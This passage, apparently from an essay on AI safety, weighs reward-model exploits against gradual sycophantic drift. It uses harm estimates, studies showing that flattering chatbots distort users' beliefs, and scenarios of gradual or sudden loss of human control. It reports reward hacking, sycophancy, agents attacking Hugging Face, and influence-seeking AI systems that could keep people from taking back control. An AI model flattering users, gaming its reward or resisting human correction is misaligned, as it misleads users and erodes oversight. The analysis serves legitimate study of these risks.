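If the errors favour worse answers, as in the earlier bell-curve example with a correlation of −0.6, the additional drift lowers true value by about 0.01 standard deviations per answer. Over a million answers, the loss is nearly 10,000 standard deviations. The cap would still be a net benefit if the average exploit were more than about 13 standard deviations worse than an ordinary answer. A faulty program that a customer relies on might well be that bad, but overrated nonsense that the user can ignore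 might not be.

A cap can also reduce drift, because some drift begins with a few extreme scores. In the example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, a rare phrasing that scored 10 led a model to agree with mistaken users 99% of the time. With scores capped at 3 and β kept at 1, the best model agrees only 30% of the time. The cap only delays the problem, because the favoured phrasing still scores 3 and an honest correction scores 1. If the developers cut β to a third, agreement rises to 80%.

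The main practical objection to a cap is that it can hide the exploits that remain. In the last row of the table, about 2,000 of the day's answers would earn the maximum score of 3, and only 134 of them would be exploits, so sorting by the capped score would no longer put exploits first. Developers can avoid this by training on the capped score but also recording the original score, where every exploit still stands out at 100.

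Developers can also avoid exchanging exploits for drift. The second row of the table shows almost no new exploits and no more drift than before. To get that result, developers have to leave β unchanged and accept a gain of 0.02 instead of 0.1. Most of the lost gain, about 0.08 points, came from the exploits.

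## Which does more harm while it goes uncorrected?

With plausible figures, drift does more total harm than exploits, because it affects far more answers and can last for months. But a single exploit can do more harm than drift if it is severe enough. Experiments have found that sycophancy does harm, at least in the short term. Nobody has measured whether such harm builds up over years, and that probably depends on whether people notice it in time to change course.

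### Adding up the harm

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

total harm = harm per affected output × affected outputs per day × days until repair.

Suppose a useless answer does one unit of harm, and drift adds 0.02 units to each of an assistant's million daily answers until the developer repairs it after 150 days. Suppose also that Version B's 1,100 daily exploits each do 5 units of harm, perhaps because people rely on broken programs, and that the developer stops them after three days.

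| | Harm per output | Outputs per day | Days until repair | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 150 | 3,000,000 |
| Exploits | 5 | 1,100 | 3 | 16,500 |
| The same exploits, but one costs 10 million | 5 for the rest | 1,100 | 3 | About 10,000,000 |

In the first two rows, drift does about 180 times as much harm as the exploits, mostly because it takes longer to repair. In a single day, drift does 20,000 units of harm and the exploits do 5,500, a ratio of less than four to one.

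The repair times could easily be reversed. OpenAI took four days to repair the GPT-4o update and eight weeks, counting from the first warning sign, to repair the agents that attacked Hugging Face. With those times, the drift would do 80,000 units of harm and the exploits 308,000.

The third row reverses the ranking without any change in repair time. Most exploits are not that harmful, but a severe one can harm people who have never used the system, as the attack on Hugging Face did. If one exploit in 11,000 does 10 million units of harm, the 3,300 exploits in the example do about 3 million units on average, the same as the drift. Yet there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,300 is that harmful. In that case, a developer would find only 16,500 units of harm and might wrongly conclude that exploits are much safer than drift.

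The estimate also assumes the drift makes answers worse, which isn't always true. And it counts fifty slightly worse answers as equal to one useless answer. Someone who thinks a million minor annoyances can never outweigh one ruined life would reject that way of adding up harms.

### What flattery does to people

The strongest experimental evidence of harm from sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. When users asked for advice, the models endorsed their actions about 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where other readers had decided the user was in the wrong. Given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former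 supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds of chat discussing a real conflict from their lives with a model that did one or the other.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on willingness to repair were two to three times as large when the conflict was imagined. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared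 with 50% of those who had received support.

People still preferred the sycophantic model. They rated its answers 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much. A warmer or more neutral tone also made no difference to how they judged the conflict, so a developer probably couldn't remove the harm just by making the model sound less friendly.

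These experiments compared support with criticism, not with a neutral answer or no answer, so some of the measured difference may be the benefit of criticism rather than the harm of flattery. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral answers as support. The participants were all in the United States, and the team asked them right after the experiment what they intended to do, but did not check whether they apologized weeks later. In the live chats, the model received only one side of the story, so some of the people it supported may have been in the right.

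The difference between support and criticism is also much larger than a typical drift. In the earlier example of weak training pressure, a model's rate of agreement with mistaken users rose from 30% to about 34%. If each additional agreement lowers someone's willingness to make amends by half a point, the average falls by 0.02 points. Judging by the spread of answers in the live study, an experiment would need roughly 200,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small.

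It could still matter across many conversations. In a million conversations with users who were in the wrong, 40,000 more users would get support instead of criticism. If the difference in the letters carried over to real life, about 10,000 fewer people would apologize or admit fault.

### Harm in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, provides evidence from ordinary use. The team looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt values that weren't their own, or act against their values. A classifier based on Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation, and the team also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

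The table applies the team's rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the scale it used for its own estimates.

| | Share of conversations | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

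Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing facts. In some conversations, users said they were being watched or followed, and Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, and quickly regretted it.

Harm may be more common than the table suggests, because a user who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot. The boundary between moderate and severe cases is also uncertain. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. The team also saw each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over time.

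Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but gave lower ratings when they had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users who acted against their values often recognized the harm, while those who adopted false beliefs did not. User ratings are therefore least likely to expose harm that users don't notice.

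It is less clear that reward training makes these conversations more common. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team couldn't tell whether the models had changed or more vulnerable people were giving feedback. In a separate test with 360 prompts written to provoke the problem, using a standard preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. Selecting answers this way doesn't seem to strongly encourage this kind of harm, but it doesn't prevent it either.

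The rates also suggest that drift does not harm everyone equally. Relationship and lifestyle conversations had moderate or severe potential about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for software development. A slight change in tone might make no difference to a programmer but be dangerous for someone who already believes that strangers are following them. An average harm of 0.02 units per answer could mean that one answer in a thousand does 20 units of harm and the others do none.

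A small shift in the average can also cause a large increase in severe cases. Suppose how much conversations distort users' beliefs follows a bell curve, and the top 0.076% are severe. If the whole curve moves up by a tenth of a standard deviation, as in version A, about 0.107% would be severe. That is 40% more, or 31,000 more conversations a day on the scale used in the table.

### Could small harms lead to a catastrophe?

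The estimate of total harm covers only the period before the developer repairs the system. Some researchers worry more about harm that nobody could repair, which might come from a sudden disaster or a slow loss of control.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes both possibilities. In the slow version, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can easily measure. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company might increase profits by manipulating its customers. At first people correct each bad measure. Later the systems become too complicated to correct without AI, which is also pursuing something measurable. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

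In the sudden version, training produces some systems that seek influence, because scoring well helps them gain it. They remain useful until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, when many of them fail together and people can't regain control. Christiano also points out that if developers are good at stopping small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one that would convince them to act.

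The slow version closely resembles diffuse drift across a whole society, since measured results improve while what people want is neglected. The sudden version does damage like that of a concentrated exploit but is harder to see beforehand, because these systems would appear to work well until the crisis.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive risk does this through an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for its goal. With an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers a collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and unemployment have already damaged trust and the economy when a cyberattack cuts off power on three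 continents. Markets crash, and governments facing crises at home can't coordinate a response.

If she is right, adding up the harm from drift and exploits separately misses part of the damage. Suppose the chance of a shock larger than s in a given year is 1/s². A society that can withstand shocks up to size 10 has a 1% chance of collapse each year. If drift halves that limit to 5, the chance rises to 4%. The drift never causes a collapse by itself, but it could leave society unable to survive an exploit that it would otherwise have withstood.

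One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports her claim that a crisis could spread quickly, but not the claim that the damage would be permanent, since those economies later recovered.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why recovery might become impossible even without a collapse. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work instead, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

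Companies and governments only have to keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or more capable, while those that refuse fall behind, for this to happen without any AI system rebelling. Remedies may also create new problems. For instance, if a government supports everyone who loses a job to AI, its citizens come to depend on that support even though the government no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues think this argument would apply even if every model did what its designers intended, so it isn't really about reward errors. Its relevance to drift is more limited: it describes how a slow change could become irreversible without any single step looking like a disaster.

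Sharma and colleagues suggest how ordinary chatbot use might contribute. People who use AI in their work will probably compete with people who don't before AI competes with everyone directly. If AI-assisted work is cheaper but reflects workers' own values less, a growing share of what society produces will also reflect those values less. Nobody has yet tested whether this is happening.

### Do people correct course?

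These arguments all assume that harm builds up faster than people can correct it. The drift in the first example did 20,000 units of harm on its first day. The table shows its total harm if the daily harm stays constant, falls as people learn to discount flattery, or grows because one bad decision leads to another.

| Harm per day | Total after 150 days | Total after 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.0 million | 6.0 million |
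| Halves every 30 days | 0.85 million | 0.87 million |
| Grows by 1% a day | 6.9 million | 37.6 million |

If people adapt this quickly, the developer adds little harm by making the repair after 300 days instead of 150, but if the harm compounds, the same delay makes it more than five times as large.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios leave out people's ability to resist. In his view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better, so society appears to slide towards disaster with little opposition. He expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to organize, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike, which was partly over AI. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and under different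 rules. Countries could then learn from each other's mistakes, which makes a permanent worldwide loss of control less likely.

The criticism is a little too broad. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, and in her account resistance to surveillance can lead governments to increase it. Kulveit's team also asks why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answers that companies could use their growing economic power to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works, and he acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also doesn't expect the resistance to be peaceful, and thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social crisis.

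The evidence from chatbots is mixed too. Users' reactions to the GPT-4o update helped get it reversed within days. But the *Science* experiments suggest that people are less likely to leave a mildly sycophantic assistant than a critical one, so switching products may reward the drift instead of correcting it. In Anthropic's data, most people who had acted on false beliefs continued to believe them. Users who regretted sending a message did recognize their mistake, but only after it had done some harm.

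Dependence can also make correction harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI might soon replace. By the time they discover a problem with the AI, they may no longer have anyone who can do the work instead. Jedlička accepts that early choices can be hard to undo, and gives the example of the width between railway rails, which became a standard that later builders had to follow.

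Christiano described the extreme form of this process on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast. He said people might delegate so much work to AI that they could no longer reverse the decision, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them from trying. Current sycophancy is far from this, since users can still close a chatbot and ask a friend. The practical danger comes earlier, if people stop maintaining alternatives to AI.

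People's standards can also shift. If they get used to constant agreement, an honest answer may start to seem rude, and new raters would then train the next model to agree even more. The GPT-5 results suggest this spiral isn't inevitable, since OpenAI reduced sycophancy once it started measuring it. But that took a standard independent of users' current preferences, and a company without one would have had less reason to change anything. If models' answers become less varied, the problem could get worse, because people might have fewer independent opinions to compare.

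### Expected harm and irreversible loss

Even people who agree on all the figures may disagree about which failure is worse. Kasirzadeh lists expected harm as one meaning of "risk", the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving bad advice and the average claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. Expected harm works well as a measure when an insurer can spread its losses over thousands of consultations, but less well when a loss would put the insurer out of business.

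Suppose a society loses 3% of everything it has to drift each year, while exploits have a 1% chance each year of destroying everything. Without either, the society would grow by 4% a year.

| | Drift | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 3% | 1% |
| Average wealth after 100 years, compared with today | 2.4 times | 18.5 times |
| Chance of losing everything within 100 years | 0% | 63% |

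The exploits give the better average result, but that average combines a 37% chance of being about 50 times richer with a 63% chance of having nothing. Someone who mainly wants to avoid irreversible loss would choose the drift and accept a much lower average.

That choice depends heavily on the 1% yearly chance, which nobody knows how to estimate. If it were 0.01%, the chance of losing everything within a century would be only about 1%, and many cautious people might prefer the exploits. Past incidents don't help much in choosing between these figures, because a century without a catastrophe would be quite likely under either.

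Drift is also the cautious choice only while society can make up its losses. If growing dependence on AI cut growth from 4% to 2% a year, society would after a century have about a seventh of the wealth it would otherwise have had. It could still recover if people then corrected the drift, but under the conditions Kulveit's team describes, they might no longer have the power to do so.
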